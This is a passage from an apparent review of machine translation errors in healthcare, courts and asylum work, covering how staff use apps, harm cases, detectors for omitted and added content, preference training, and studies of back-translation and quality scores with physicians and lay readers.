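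Averages like these can hide a critical error. If 32 lines scored 5 for completeness and one scored 1 because it lost nearly all its content, the average would still be 4.88. The study does not count errors, and its actors spoke from a script in one language pair. Singh and colleagues propose using the app for routine exchanges, with a certified interpreter able to step in. They read Section 1557 as generally requiring more than AI alone.

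Spoken machine interpreting attracts interest partly because it costs less. Singh and colleagues estimate that ten minutes of conversation costs three or four cents with LingualAI and $6.90 to $10.60 with a telephone or video interpreter.

### What staff already use apps for

Many public service workers have started using machine translation without waiting for trials. Wang (2025), in *A Survey-Based Analysis About Consequential Risk of Errors and Ethical Complexities*, cites a 2024 survey by the translation researcher Lucas Nunes Vieira of 2,520 people working in British public services. At least 33% had used machine translation at work, and over half of those users said they did so on their own devices. Workplace training had never covered machine translation for 72% of respondents, although 15% said their employer recommended it.

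The 828 users in the survey described both spoken and written uses, and many involved much more than giving directions to a waiting room. A children's nurse used machine translation to take patients' histories in an emergency department and explain the plan of care. A pharmacist used it to ask patients which drugs they were taking. A social worker used it for safeguarding (protecting people from abuse or neglect), and police officers used it to question victims and tell people they were under arrest.

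Twenty-one users mentioned obtaining consent, although the survey had not asked about it. A patient who holds out an arm for a blood test may not have understood that the test is for a sexually transmitted infection.

The National Health Service officially advises against machine translation, but staff used it when time was short, when patients preferred it, or when interpreting services had failed them. Even when interpreters are available, staff don't always use them. Brandenberger and colleagues cite a children's emergency department that had telephone interpreters around the clock but used professional interpreting for only 15% of patients who did not speak the local languages.

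Users in the British survey were highly satisfied with machine translation, but most did not speak the languages they were translating into. Feinberg and colleagues cite research on live consultations in which health professionals reported achieving their goals more than 80% of the time but being satisfied with the quality of communication only 54% of the time.

### Harm to patients

The British survey produced no example of machine translation directly causing a death, but Wang describes a death in which its use came up at the inquest. Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old from Rochdale in northern England, died in 2020 of a respiratory condition that the coroner attributed to mould in his home. His mother spoke limited English. A doctor had used Google Translate instead of a telephone interpreter to tell the family to take him to hospital if he struggled to breathe again. The coroner found that the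 family should have received clear instructions through "an appropriate translator". The case documents a failure to use an interpreter in a critical conversation, but it does not prove a translation error because Wang identifies no mistranslated or missing words.

In the same paper, Wang cites a 2023 BBC finding that interpreting problems had contributed to at least 80 cases in England between 2018 and 2022 in which babies died or suffered serious brain injuries. The BBC also found that some staff used online translation tools for critical information. The 80 cases cover interpreting problems of every kind, and Wang does not report how many involved software.

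Wang collected these cases from the top results of web searches for news reports, which cannot show how common such incidents are. Spoken errors are also hard to trace unless the app keeps a log, as the app used at California's court counters did. The use of Google Translate in the Ishak case is on record because the doctor admitted it.

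## Automatic detection of missing and added content

Software can check a translation before anyone relies on it, which would help most when nobody present knows both languages. A detector computes a score from the source text, the translation and sometimes data from inside the translation system. The hospital or court using the detector sets a threshold, and any translation that scores on the wrong side of that threshold triggers a warning.

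Researchers built most detectors to find hallucinations, and many of these detectors barely respond to omissions. The more successful methods for detecting omissions check the source for words with no counterpart in the translation.

### Signals inside the translation system

The cheapest signal is the system's own confidence, the average logarithm of its token probabilities. For a translation of *n* tokens, this is

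(1/*n*) × [log P(*y*₁ | *x*) + log P(*y*₂ | *y*₁, *x*) + … + log P(*y*ₙ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁, *x*)]

The average log-probability of the words in a translation is close to zero when the system gave every word a probability close to 1, and more negative when some probabilities were low. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro and colleagues tested this average against methods that earlier researchers had designed specifically to detect hallucinations, and it beat them all. It is a weaker sign of omission, because it stays high when a system skips a clause but gives a high probability to every word it does write.

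Another internal signal is the source's share in each output token, which Xu and colleagues also measured. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, calculated it with a method called ALTI+ and averaged it over the translation. A low average suggests a hallucination. (Xu and colleagues found the opposite, but in hallucinations from damaged input.)

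To detect omissions, Dale and colleagues calculated in *HalOmi* how much the translation drew on each source token and averaged over the source instead of the output. A low score on this variant, ALTIᵀ, suggests that the model did not use some source words.

Both signals require access to the translation system's calculations. A hospital that uses a commercial app normally doesn't have it.

### Comparing the two texts from outside

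Other detectors need only the source and the translation. LaBSE is a network that converts a sentence in any of its languages into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives sentences with similar meanings similar lists. If *u* is the list for the source and *v* the list for the translation, their cosine similarity is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. BLASER also starts from embeddings, but its developers trained it further to predict how similar two sentences are in meaning.

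A third approach uses entailment, in which the truth of one sentence guarantees the truth of another. A network estimates the probability that the source entails the translation and the probability that the translation entails the source, and the detector multiplies the two. The second probability is essential for detecting omissions. Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?*, checked only whether the source entailed the translation, so their definition accepts "it is cold" as a version of "it is cold and wet". Checking whether the translation also entails the source lowers the product, because "it is cold" doesn't guarantee that it is wet.

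The table shows three of these scores for English sentences that the *HalOmi* system translated into Spanish. In all three columns, a lower number is worse.

| English source | Spanish translation | Average log-probability | ALTIᵀ | LaBSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A remark about a comedian who never edited Wikipedia | Correct | −0.74 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Most televisions are made "in a way" to please the public | Lacks "in a way" | −0.47 | 0.61 | 0.89 |
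| A tomb's discovery, then a sentence on robbed tombs | Lacks the second sentence | −0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| "Jeez." | Correct | −1.99 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| A date and time | A statement about a social security bill | −2.40 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

The translation that omits a whole sentence about tombs has a better average log-probability than the correct translation in the first row, so no confidence threshold could flag the omission without also flagging the correct translation. ALTIᵀ separates the two clearly. LaBSE also ranks them correctly, but any LaBSE threshold strict enough to catch the tomb omission would also flag "Jeez.", which the system translated well. A detector may therefore raise false alarms on many of the short replies in interviews and consultations.

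### Ranking scores on HalOmi

Researchers usually compare detectors by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one bad translation and one good one at random. ROC AUC is the probability that the detector gives the bad one the worse score. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Because *HalOmi* grades errors by extent, Dale and colleagues extended the idea to several grades:

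score = 1 − (pairs in the wrong order) / (all pairs with different grades)

A detector with a score of 0.89 puts 11 pairs in 100 in the wrong order.

The table gives averages over all 18 translation directions. For omissions, the researchers first set aside every translation that also contained a hallucination.

| Detector | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.79 | 0.56 |
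| ALTI | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| ALTIᵀ | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| COMET-QE, an early trained quality score | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| LaBSE | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Two-way entailment | 0.67 | 0.65 |

Omissions were generally harder to detect than hallucinations. The best omission score in the table is close to the best hallucination score, but it comes from ALTIᵀ, an internal method. Among the external methods listed, the best score is 0.78 for hallucinations and 0.65 for omissions.

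Detection was also less accurate in low-resource languages. The best score for hallucinations was 0.89 in high-resource directions and 0.79 in low-resource ones. Two-way entailment fell close to chance in low-resource directions, probably because its network was trained on little text in those languages. When the researchers counted hallucinations and omissions together, entailment averaged 0.79 in high-resource directions and 0.52 in low-resource ones, and LaBSE fell from 0.83 to 0.67. BLASER fell least, from 0.85 to 0.79, but scored only 0.61 from Yoruba into Spanish. An asylum office would therefore get the least reliable warnings in the languages where translation systems make the most errors.

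Dale and colleagues also induced errors artificially by weakening the connection between the translation system's encoder and decoder. On these translations, ALTIᵀ's score for detecting omissions fell from 0.77 to 0.62, and entailment scored higher. A developer who tests detectors only on artificial errors could easily choose the wrong one.

### Quality scores when part of the content is missing

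Quality estimation (QE) is the most common way to check translations automatically. CometKiwi and xCOMET are neural networks trained on human quality ratings of translations to predict a score for a new translation. They work well on typical output, but a high average score doesn't rule out a missing clause.

Guerreiro and colleagues found that COMET-QE, an older relative of CometKiwi and xCOMET, missed almost all hallucinations unrelated to the source. They suspected that its training data contained too few very bad translations. Newer systems handle such extreme cases better. In *M2PO*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) scored the *HalOmi* translations with the largest CometKiwi model. The average score was 64 out of 100 for translations without omissions, 36 for partial omissions and 9 for full ones. The averages fall as omissions get worse, but individual scores vary a lot. Including partial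 omissions lowered the correlation with human omission labels from 0.66 to 0.54 for CometKiwi and from 0.73 to 0.62 for xCOMET.

Some of that drop is expected, since leaving out the middle grade makes the task easier for any method. A word aligner and an LLM-based score in the same comparison also lost about 0.08 or 0.09. But CometKiwi lost the most and had the lowest correlation when partial omissions were included.

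One of Wang and colleagues' examples is a German notice telling people to recycle only containers that are completely empty. A small translation model produced "Please submit emptied containers for recycling", which leaves out both "only" and "completely". GPT-4o-mini's version kept "only" but left out "completely". CometKiwi scored the first version 69 and the second 45, even though the first omits more of the instruction. The second version's odd verb ("contribute emptied containers to recycling") may have lowered its score. xCOMET scored the second version slightly higher than the first.

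*Penalizing Length* (2025) compared translations of equal quality but different lengths in ten language pairs and reported that trained QE systems tended to score the shorter one higher. Dropping a few words could therefore raise a score slightly. LLMs asked to judge quality were roughly neutral or scored longer versions higher.

*Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) found that automatic metrics, including MetricX24, the best of those tested, responded inconsistently to omissions. In *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a project covering 1,600 languages, reviewers found that metric scores mostly matched human judgments but were sometimes much too high when crucial information was missing or wrong.

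### Matching words across a whole document

A single score for a sentence doesn't show the reviewer where to look. Word alignment does, by pairing words in the source with words in the translation. The method that Wastl and colleagues built on in August 2026 gives every token in both documents an embedding that reflects its context. It then calculates *S*ᵢⱼ, the cosine similarity between source token *i* and translation token *j*, and scores each source token by its best match:

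omission score of token *i* = 1 − maxⱼ *S*ᵢⱼ

If the closest match for "ibuprofen" has a similarity of 0.9, the word's omission score is 0.1. If the similarity is only 0.3, the score is 0.7, and the word may be missing. Swapping the two documents gives a score for additions.

Omissions are harder to detect in long documents, because a word missing from one sentence may appear in another. If a discharge sheet mentions ibuprofen twice and the translation drops the second mention, that mention can still match the translation of the first. Wastl and colleagues reduced such false matches with a program that divides both documents in half, finds which halves correspond, and discards the unlikely combinations. It repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks until it reaches single tokens.

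They tested it on the WMT 2024 annotations described earlier.

| Language pair | Omissions, plain matching | Omissions, narrowed search | Additions, narrowed search |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 0.831 | 0.867 | 0.863 |
| Japanese–Chinese | 0.733 | 0.788 | 0.771 |

These ROC AUC scores are for single tokens, so they are not comparable with the *HalOmi* scores for whole sentences. The method is still promising for written statements, because it works without access to the translation system or splitting the text into sentences, and it can highlight the suspect passage. However, it depends on good embeddings, and this test covered only two language pairs, both with plenty of training text.

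Asking an LLM to align the words directly did not work on whole documents. GPT-5.4-mini's alignment error rate was above 0.93 on documents in every language pair, compared with 0.18 to 0.63 on single sentences, depending on the pair. The model had only one example to work from, and further training might help.

### LLMs as checkers

An LLM can instead read the source and the translation and judge whether something is wrong. *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* (Benkirane, Gongas and colleagues, 2024) tested eight LLMs this way on *HalOmi*. It scored them by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect yes-or-no answers and about 0 for guesses, even when errors are rare. In high-resource directions, Llama 3 70B beat BLASER by 0.16. In low-resource directions, the best LLM, Claude Sonnet, did about as well as BLASER. From Yoruba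 into Spanish, BLASER and six of the 14 methods were close to guessing.

The researchers dropped six sentence pairs because the LLMs' content filters blocked them. That is a tiny share of *HalOmi*, but a filter that blocks the translation of a torture survivor's statement could also block the automatic check of that translation.

Gogoulou and colleagues gave open LLMs two translations and asked which contained the hallucination. Between English and French or German, the best LLM outperformed an entailment network in every direction except French into English, where it did worse. A clinic would need a model to judge a single translation, which is harder than choosing the worse of two.

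These studies were about hallucinations. In 2021 and 2022, the WMT conference set the broader task of critical-error detection, in which a system decides whether a translation seriously distorts the meaning. In *Towards Reliable Machine Translation*, Chopra, Sparrenberg and Sifa (2026) tested LLMs on the English–German data from both years and on SynCED-EnDe, a newer set in which most errors are artificial. In their basic instruction, they told the model to flag any major shift in meaning, omission or inaccuracy. The table gives MCC scores.

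| Test set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT 2021 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| WMT 2022 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| SynCED-EnDe | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o looks almost perfect on the artificial errors but mediocre on WMT 2021, where Chopra and colleagues say the changes in meaning are subtler. Further training on about 171,500 examples, 155,511 of them from WMT 2022, improved GPT-4o-mini's results greatly on the 2022 test but much less on the 2021 test, so it may have learned what errors look like in the 2022 data rather than how to find critical errors in general. The study doesn't report results for omissions separately. Newer models would probably do better.

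Research on medical notes written by AI scribes suggests that LLMs are especially poor at detecting omissions. According to *One note in three* (2026), LLM judges scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, where 0.5 is chance, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when content was missing. The scribes worked in a single language, so the results may not carry over exactly to translation.

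*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) connects this to AbsenceBench, a 2025 test in which LLMs compared an original document with an edited copy. The LLMs found nearly all the insertions but did far worse on deletions, likely because an LLM works by relating the tokens in its input to one another, and a gap contains no token. Marking the places where text had been removed helped, but a checker can only do this if it already knows where the gaps are.

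A more practical remedy is to have the LLM first list the facts in the source, then look for each one separately. This method caught only 24.6% of medical notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of those without one. Each warning included the missing fact.

Chatterjee and colleagues used translation metrics and LLMs as baselines for *HAT*. The labels in *HAT* mark only hallucinations, so a high score on it would not show that a detector can find a missing sentence.

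### How many warnings are correct

A court or hospital deciding which sentences a translator should review needs to know what share of warnings will be correct. That share depends on how common errors are, and ROC AUC does not measure it.

Suppose a detector has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of sentences with an error, and a *specificity* of 90%, meaning it passes 90% of sentences without one. It checks 10,000 sentences, 1% of which contain an error.

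| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with an error | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound sentences | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 warnings are correct, a precision of about 8%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*,

precision = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

At an error rate of 1 in 3,000 sentences, the lower bound from HalloMTBench, the same detector finds three errors in 10,000 sentences and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is about 0.3%.

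The detector is useful despite its low precision. At 1% prevalence, a translator who reads the 1,080 flagged sentences finds 90 errors, while 1,080 sentences picked at random would contain about 11. Among the sentences the detector does not flag, the error rate is about 1 in 900, down from 1 in 100 overall. Reading the flagged sentences is a good use of translators' time at an agency with thousands of routine letters and few translators.

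Reviewing only flagged sentences is much harder to justify for a single asylum statement. At 1% prevalence, a 200-sentence statement has two errors on average, and the detector would flag about 22 sentences. If it caught each error independently, it would miss at least one of the two about 19% of the time. When one lost negation can decide the case, a translator should read the whole statement and use the warnings to choose which sentences to check again.

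Real detectors can be worse than this example. In the German–English collection that Dale and colleagues used in 2022, about 9% of the translations were hallucinations, because the collectors had picked suspicious ones. LaBSE had a ROC AUC of 0.92 there, but with its threshold set to catch 90% of the hallucinations, only 26% of its warnings were correct. It must have flagged about a quarter of the translations without a hallucination, though some of those had other errors. For hallucinations with no connection to the source, precision was 70%.

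GPT-4o came closer to the example on the WMT 2022 test, where 951 of 17,280 translations had critical errors. Chopra and colleagues' scores imply that it flagged nearly all of these, but also about one in ten of the translations without critical errors, so only about 35% of its warnings were correct. If only 1% of translations had critical errors, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that fewer than 10% of its warnings were correct.

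Raising specificity is the most effective way to cut false alarms. With a specificity of 99% instead of 90%, the detector in the example would raise 99 false alarms, and nearly half of its warnings would be correct. But a stricter threshold usually lowers sensitivity, and one that works for one kind of text may fail on another. Benkirane and colleagues set the thresholds for their embedding methods on German and English, and these worked well for other high-resource languages but poorly for low-resource ones. Before relying on warnings about Pashto statements, an asylum office would need to calibrate the detector on Pashto statements that a translator had already checked.

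The detectors' scores also depend on how much text is missing, not on how important it is. In the Spanish examples above, the translation without "in a way" got good scores from all three methods, and a translation that dropped "not" could score just as well. A safer review policy would send every sentence containing a dose, date, name or negation to a translator, whatever its score.

### Training models to prefer complete translations

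Developers can also make these errors rarer. One method, preference training, shows a model pairs of translations and adjusts it to make the better one more likely. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg applied this to hallucinations in *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*. They had an LLM translate a large set of English sentences, ran a detector over the results, and paired hallucinated translations with accurate ones. The method used no new human annotation. According to Slator's *How Apple Wants to Fix Hallucinations in AI Translation*, hallucinations fell by 96% in five language pairs and by 89% in three languages not included in the training. Overall quality stayed about the same. Of the eight target languages, all but Chinese are European.

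The quality of the pairs depends on the scores that rank them, and QE scores can favour a fluent translation that omits something. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini classify how faithful each candidate translation was, and multiplied its CometKiwi score by 1.0 for a full match, 0.7 or 0.3 for a partial one, and 0.1 for none. This helps but does not always correct the ranking. In the recycling example, it lowers the score of the version without "only" from 69 to 49, which is still above the better version's 45. GPT-4o-mini had classed the better version as a full match even though "completely" was missing.

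Despite such slips, training a nine-billion-parameter model this way cut the share of translations with partial errors from between 6% and 7% to 3.0%. Ordinary preference training with CometKiwi scores left it at 6.1%. An LLM measured those shares, but human annotators found a similar improvement when they checked 450 translations from English into Chinese, German and Japanese, chosen to include difficult cases. The share that fully matched the source rose from 72.7% to 89.1%.

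*Word Alignment as Preference for Machine Translation* describes an earlier method that ranked the training pairs by how well their words aligned. Wang and colleagues note that this kind of training often lowers general translation quality. None of these experiments covered low-resource languages such as Tigrinya or Pashto, which have fewer good translations to use as preferred examples and weaker detectors for identifying them.

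### Retrying, segmenting and switching systems

A system can also replace a suspect translation before the user receives it. Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 German–English translations that their log-probability detector had flagged. For each, they had the same NMT network produce ten alternatives with parts of the network randomly switched off, and used COMET-QE to choose the best. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell by two thirds. Nearly all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. Most of the hallucinations had therefore occurred by chance in a single run. Those unrelated to the source were the hardest to fix. Slator notes that a detector has to check every translation, and that the user has to wait for another run when one is flagged.

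Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that an LLM is less likely to shorten its output when it translates a long document in segments. Segmenting also lets a program check that each segment has a non-empty translation. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a system that splits a text into segments, gives the model the preceding translation as context, and tries again or switches to another method if a check suggests an omission. Its evaluation tested whether the checks triggered the right action, but did not measure how many naturally occurring omissions they caught. The best segment size remains an open question.

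Switching to a different system makes sense when the first one is likely to repeat its mistake. In their 2023 study of M2M-100, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues found that hallucinations often persisted when a related model trained on the same data retranslated the sentence, while a less similar system gave much better results. Switching also makes sense when a safety filter causes omissions, because most of the sentences that Gemini 1.5 Pro left out of the Ottoman soldier's memoir were still missing after a second attempt.

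## What a reader who cannot read both languages can catch

Even with a good detector, someone has to decide whether to use the translation, and that person often reads only one of the two languages. For example, a doctor handing out discharge instructions translated into Chinese can read only the English source, and a judge in an asylum case can read only the English translation of a Pashto source. Few have someone who can compare the two, as YR's daughter did in *AA v SOSHD*, and even she missed a sentence.

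Many people who cannot read both languages use back-translation, in which software translates the output back into the language they know so they can compare it with the original. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often do this by hand because translation apps lack a function for it, and that experts still debate whether the method is sound. The main alternative is a quality estimation (QE) score, which lay people find hard to interpret as a bare number. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) tested the two methods with 65 physicians, each of whom was given one or the other. QE led to better decisions overall, but back-translation exposed more of the dangerous errors.

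### The return trip

Suppose a system translates "Take one tablet twice a day with food but do not take it with ibuprofen" into Spanish as "Tome un comprimido dos veces al día con comida." The back-translation into English is "Take one tablet twice a day with food." A doctor who knows no Spanish can see that the ibuprofen warning is missing. The back-translation software works only from the Spanish, so it could restore the warning only by guessing.

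"Hold the kidney medicine" is harder to check. Suppose the Spanish says "Mantenga la medicina para el riñón", which tells the patient to keep the medicine. *Mantener* can also mean "hold", so translating it back into English may produce the doctor's original wording. The second mistake then hides the first, and the doctor approves an instruction that says the opposite of what they meant. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on checking farm machinery manuals, mentions an older example, the idiom "tit for tat", which can be translated badly and still come back unchanged.

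Translating the output back into English can also add errors. One sentence in the physician experiment said that a patient had lost consciousness "after getting an IV placed". Google Translate's Chinese came back as "you lose consciousness after the vein injection". Chinese verbs have no tense, so the switch to the present probably happened in the translation back into English. The "vein injection" came from the translation into Chinese, which does mention an injection. A physician who reads only English cannot tell which error is in the text the patient will receive.

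Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, measured how often translating a text back into English hides an error. They used GPT-4o to insert small errors into human translations of COVID-19 texts in five languages, then put the results back into English with Google Translate. GPT-4 judged whether each error was still visible, and found 88% of the meaning-changing additions, 87% of the omissions and 90% of the altered meanings. About one omission in eight was therefore hidden. Most of the omissions were only a word or two long, and translation software can fill a gap that short by guessing more easily than it can replace a missing warning.

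Back-translation can also work as an automatic check. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested this on 3,000 English translations of Pali texts by translating each one back into Pali and measuring how much of the original wording survived. The worst-scoring 20% contained 67.1% of the major errors, and 23.2% of the translations in that group had a major error. The sample had unusually many errors, so a reviewer of ordinary output would find fewer. A score that needed no back-translation did slightly better, finding 71.0% of the major errors, mostly the same ones.

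### Sixty-five physicians and 28 sentences

Mehandru and colleagues took their 28 sentences from six real emergency discharge instructions, favouring complex sentences and words with several meanings, and used Google Translate to translate them into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians judged 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate. They rated nine as carrying at least a moderate clinical risk, including one as life-threatening.

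None of the 65 physicians knew Chinese, but nearly a third said they used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month. They first saw each English sentence with only its Chinese translation. They said whether they would give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and how confident they were on a scale of 1 to 5. Then they judged the same 28 sentences again. This time, 35 physicians chosen at random also saw a back-translation by Google Translate, and the other 30 saw a quality estimation (QE) label.

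The label came from COMET-QE, which gave each translation a score between −1 and 1. The researchers turned the scores into three labels: the meaning was consistent with the source, the translation retained most of the meaning, or it preserved only some of the meaning and missed significant parts. They set the cut-offs, 0.101 and 0.072, using one bilingual physician's judgements of 125 other sentences. A difference of 0.03 could therefore move a translation from the best label to the worst.

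The main measure, confidence-weighted accuracy, rewards physicians for being sure when they are right and penalises them for being sure when they are wrong. For *S* sentences, with confidence *c* on each,

score = (100/*S*) × Σ (± *c*/5)

where the sign is plus for a right decision and minus for a wrong one. A physician who was always right and fully confident would score 100, and one who was right half the time with steady confidence would score 0.

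The QE group's score rose from 11.2 without help to 19.6 with it. The back-translation group's score rose from 7.9 to 8.6, which could easily be due to chance. But the back-translation group did much better on the riskier translations. The table shows the share of physicians who decided correctly on six of them.

| What the English said | Clinical risk | Back-translation | QE label |
|---|---|---|---|
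| A vasovagal response made the patient faint | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Norco for pain, but no drinking or driving | Moderate | 71% | 43% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Start two antibiotics, with doses | High | 94% | 53% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |

COMET-QE's mistakes explain much of this gap. Of the nine risky translations, it gave two the best label, five the middle label and only two the strongest warning. A physician who trusted the labels had little reason to withhold the other seven. With a back-translation, the physician could notice strange English and assess it using medical knowledge, which a general quality score doesn't draw on.

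The back-translation group caught many bad translations, but their overall score barely changed. They probably also withheld many good ones, because a poor back-translation can make a good translation look wrong. The QE group did better on the adequate translations. So part of back-translation's advantage may have come from making people more cautious, rather than better at telling good translations from bad.

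Greater caution may still be right for doses. The measure counts withholding a good instruction and handing over a dangerous one as equal mistakes, but a hospital would consider the second worse. But risky translations are much rarer in ordinary discharge instructions than in this sample, so in routine use most alarms would be false, and patients would lose useful instructions.

Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of help but did not test this. Physicians had little confidence in using the system in clinical work with either one. The QE group rated their confidence at 2.6 out of 5 on average and the back-translation group at 1.6, although the back-translation group had caught more of the dangerous errors.

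### Questions instead of a second text

Comparing two nearly identical paragraphs is tedious, and a reader can easily overlook a missing phrase. AskQE, a method introduced by Ki and colleagues in a paper of the same name, replaces the comparison with questions and answers. GPT-4o first breaks the source sentence into short facts, and another program discards any that contradict the sentence. An LLM then writes questions, three or four on average, from the sentence and the remaining facts. It answers each question from the source and again from the back-translation. If the answers differ, the translation may be wrong.

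In one test sentence, the source gave the size of coronavirus genomes as a range, and the Spanish version had lost the lower limit.

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the back-translation |
|---|---|---|
| What is the range? | 26.4 to 31.7 kilobases | 31.7 kilobases |
| What is the lower limit? | 26.4 kilobases | 31.7 kilobases |
| What is the upper limit? | 31.7 kilobases | 31.7 kilobases |

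AskQE can also produce a score. With *N* questions and a similarity *D* between the two answers to each,

AskQE = (1/*N*) × Σ *D*(answer from source, answer from back-translation)

The three pairs above score 0.67, 0.5 and 1 for shared words, an average of 0.72. A reader cannot see from the average what is obvious in the second row, so the table is more useful than the score.

AskQE can miss an addition because it generates all its questions from the source. Suppose the Spanish translation tells the patient to take the tablets "for ten days", but the English source gives no duration. The questions might cover how many tablets to take, how often, and what to avoid, and the answers would all match. None would cover how long to take them. A broad question sometimes catches an addition anyway. One translation about public transit cards added an address to the name that people had to register.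 The question "What is mandatory?" revealed the difference, but a yes-or-no question about registering a real name did not.

AskQE's scores also barely distinguished meaning-changing additions from harmless changes. Harmless changes, such as a synonym or a spelling mistake, averaged between 0.812 and 0.840, and meaning-changing additions averaged 0.809. Omissions averaged 0.746 and reversed or altered meanings 0.475, so AskQE separated both from the harmless changes.

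GPT-4o had created all of those errors. The researchers also scored a collection of biomedical translations with natural errors, grouping them by the worst error in each. The gaps between groups were much smaller, with scores of 0.736 for neutral errors (the mildest grade), 0.720 for minor, 0.700 for major and 0.688 for critical ones. The researchers then simulated a user who accepts or rejects each translation based on its score. AskQE's decisions matched those implied by professional translators' annotations 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a score based on back-translation alone and about 60% to 64% for trained QE systems. But only 44 of the 6,737 errors in the collection were additions, and the annotation had no category for omissions, so it is unknown how well AskQE finds naturally occurring omissions.

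### Safe to share with a neighbour?

That simulation involved no human decisions. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked English speakers with little or no Spanish to decide whether each of 20 Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance was safe to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer first. Five bilingual annotators had supplied the right answers, and half of the translations were safe. Each participant decided first without feedback, then with one of four kinds. The analysis covers 72 people, 18 for each kind of feedback.

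| Feedback | Right alone | Right with feedback | Right on unsafe translations, with feedback | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| An LLM's explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| AskQE's questions and answers | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

Back-translation and the question table improved accuracy most, by about 11 percentage points each, and the difference between them was not significant. The highlights, which marked words in the Spanish text the participants could not read, did not help significantly. The LLM's explanations helped people reject unsafe translations but also led them to abandon correct answers more often than any other feedback did. Participants still rated the explanations as helpful as the question table.

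Without feedback, people correctly judged 51% of the unsafe translations, which is close to guessing. With the best feedback, they still approved nearly a third of them. The unsafe set included only two omissions and one addition, so these percentages mostly show how well people judged translations that altered the meaning.

An earlier study of back-translation had less encouraging results. Its 52 users had to communicate in a language they did not know to book a hotel room. According to *INVAR-Agri*'s summary, back-translation raised their confidence but not the quality of their translations. Those users had to compose a message, though, while the later participants only had to accept or reject one, and it is easier to recognise a bad translation than to repair it.

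### Readers who see only the translation

Back-translation does not help someone who reads only the language of the translation. If an asylum officer has English text translated back into Pashto, the officer cannot read the result and can only look for anything that seems odd in the English.

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, studied readers in this position by testing 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington, D.C. The visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps to a lost item. For each of four messages, they saw the Spanish and an English translation, judged the translation, and chose which of two pictures matched the message. The first and last translations were correct. Depending on the group, the middle two were clumsy, wrong in a way that did not affect the choice, or misleading. In one misleading translation, the Spanish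 speaker said she had stepped on letters and signs from many languages, but the English told the reader to "write" them, which pointed towards a wall of handwritten notes instead of a decorated floor.

The 63 visitors who knew no Spanish noticed none of the three kinds of error, not even the clumsy English that other English speakers had spotted in earlier checks. The 353 with some Spanish noticed only the clumsy translations. The misleading translations made both groups choose the wrong picture more often, but their confidence did not fall. The 36 visitors with good Spanish noticed all three kinds of error and chose the right picture equally often throughout.

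After each choice, the visitors learned whether they had been right. Those who had seen misleading translations were more likely to report trying to compare the English with the Spanish, without much success if they knew little Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that people relied on bad translations because they had no other way to decide, rather than because they believed them. The visitors were playing a game, and a mistake lost them a point. A judge would presumably read more carefully, but that would not reveal an omission that left the translation fluent.

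### Quality scores and getting the job done

A QE label helps the reader only if the score behind it predicts whether the translation will serve its purpose. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae tested this in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026), using COMET-QE scores and two tasks. The asylum case in which "I" became "we" inspired one of the tasks. For that task, four open LLMs translated 360 short English passages, each about a single person, into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation.

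EuroLLM had the highest or joint-highest quality scores in all three languages, but readers of its translations counted people correctly only 77% to 81% of the time. Gemma 3 had slightly lower quality scores, but its readers counted correctly 87% to 89% of the time. Errors usually occurred because the translation switched between masculine and feminine forms, which made one architect seem to be two people. Each sentence looked acceptable on its own, so the error was noticeable only when the sentences were read together.

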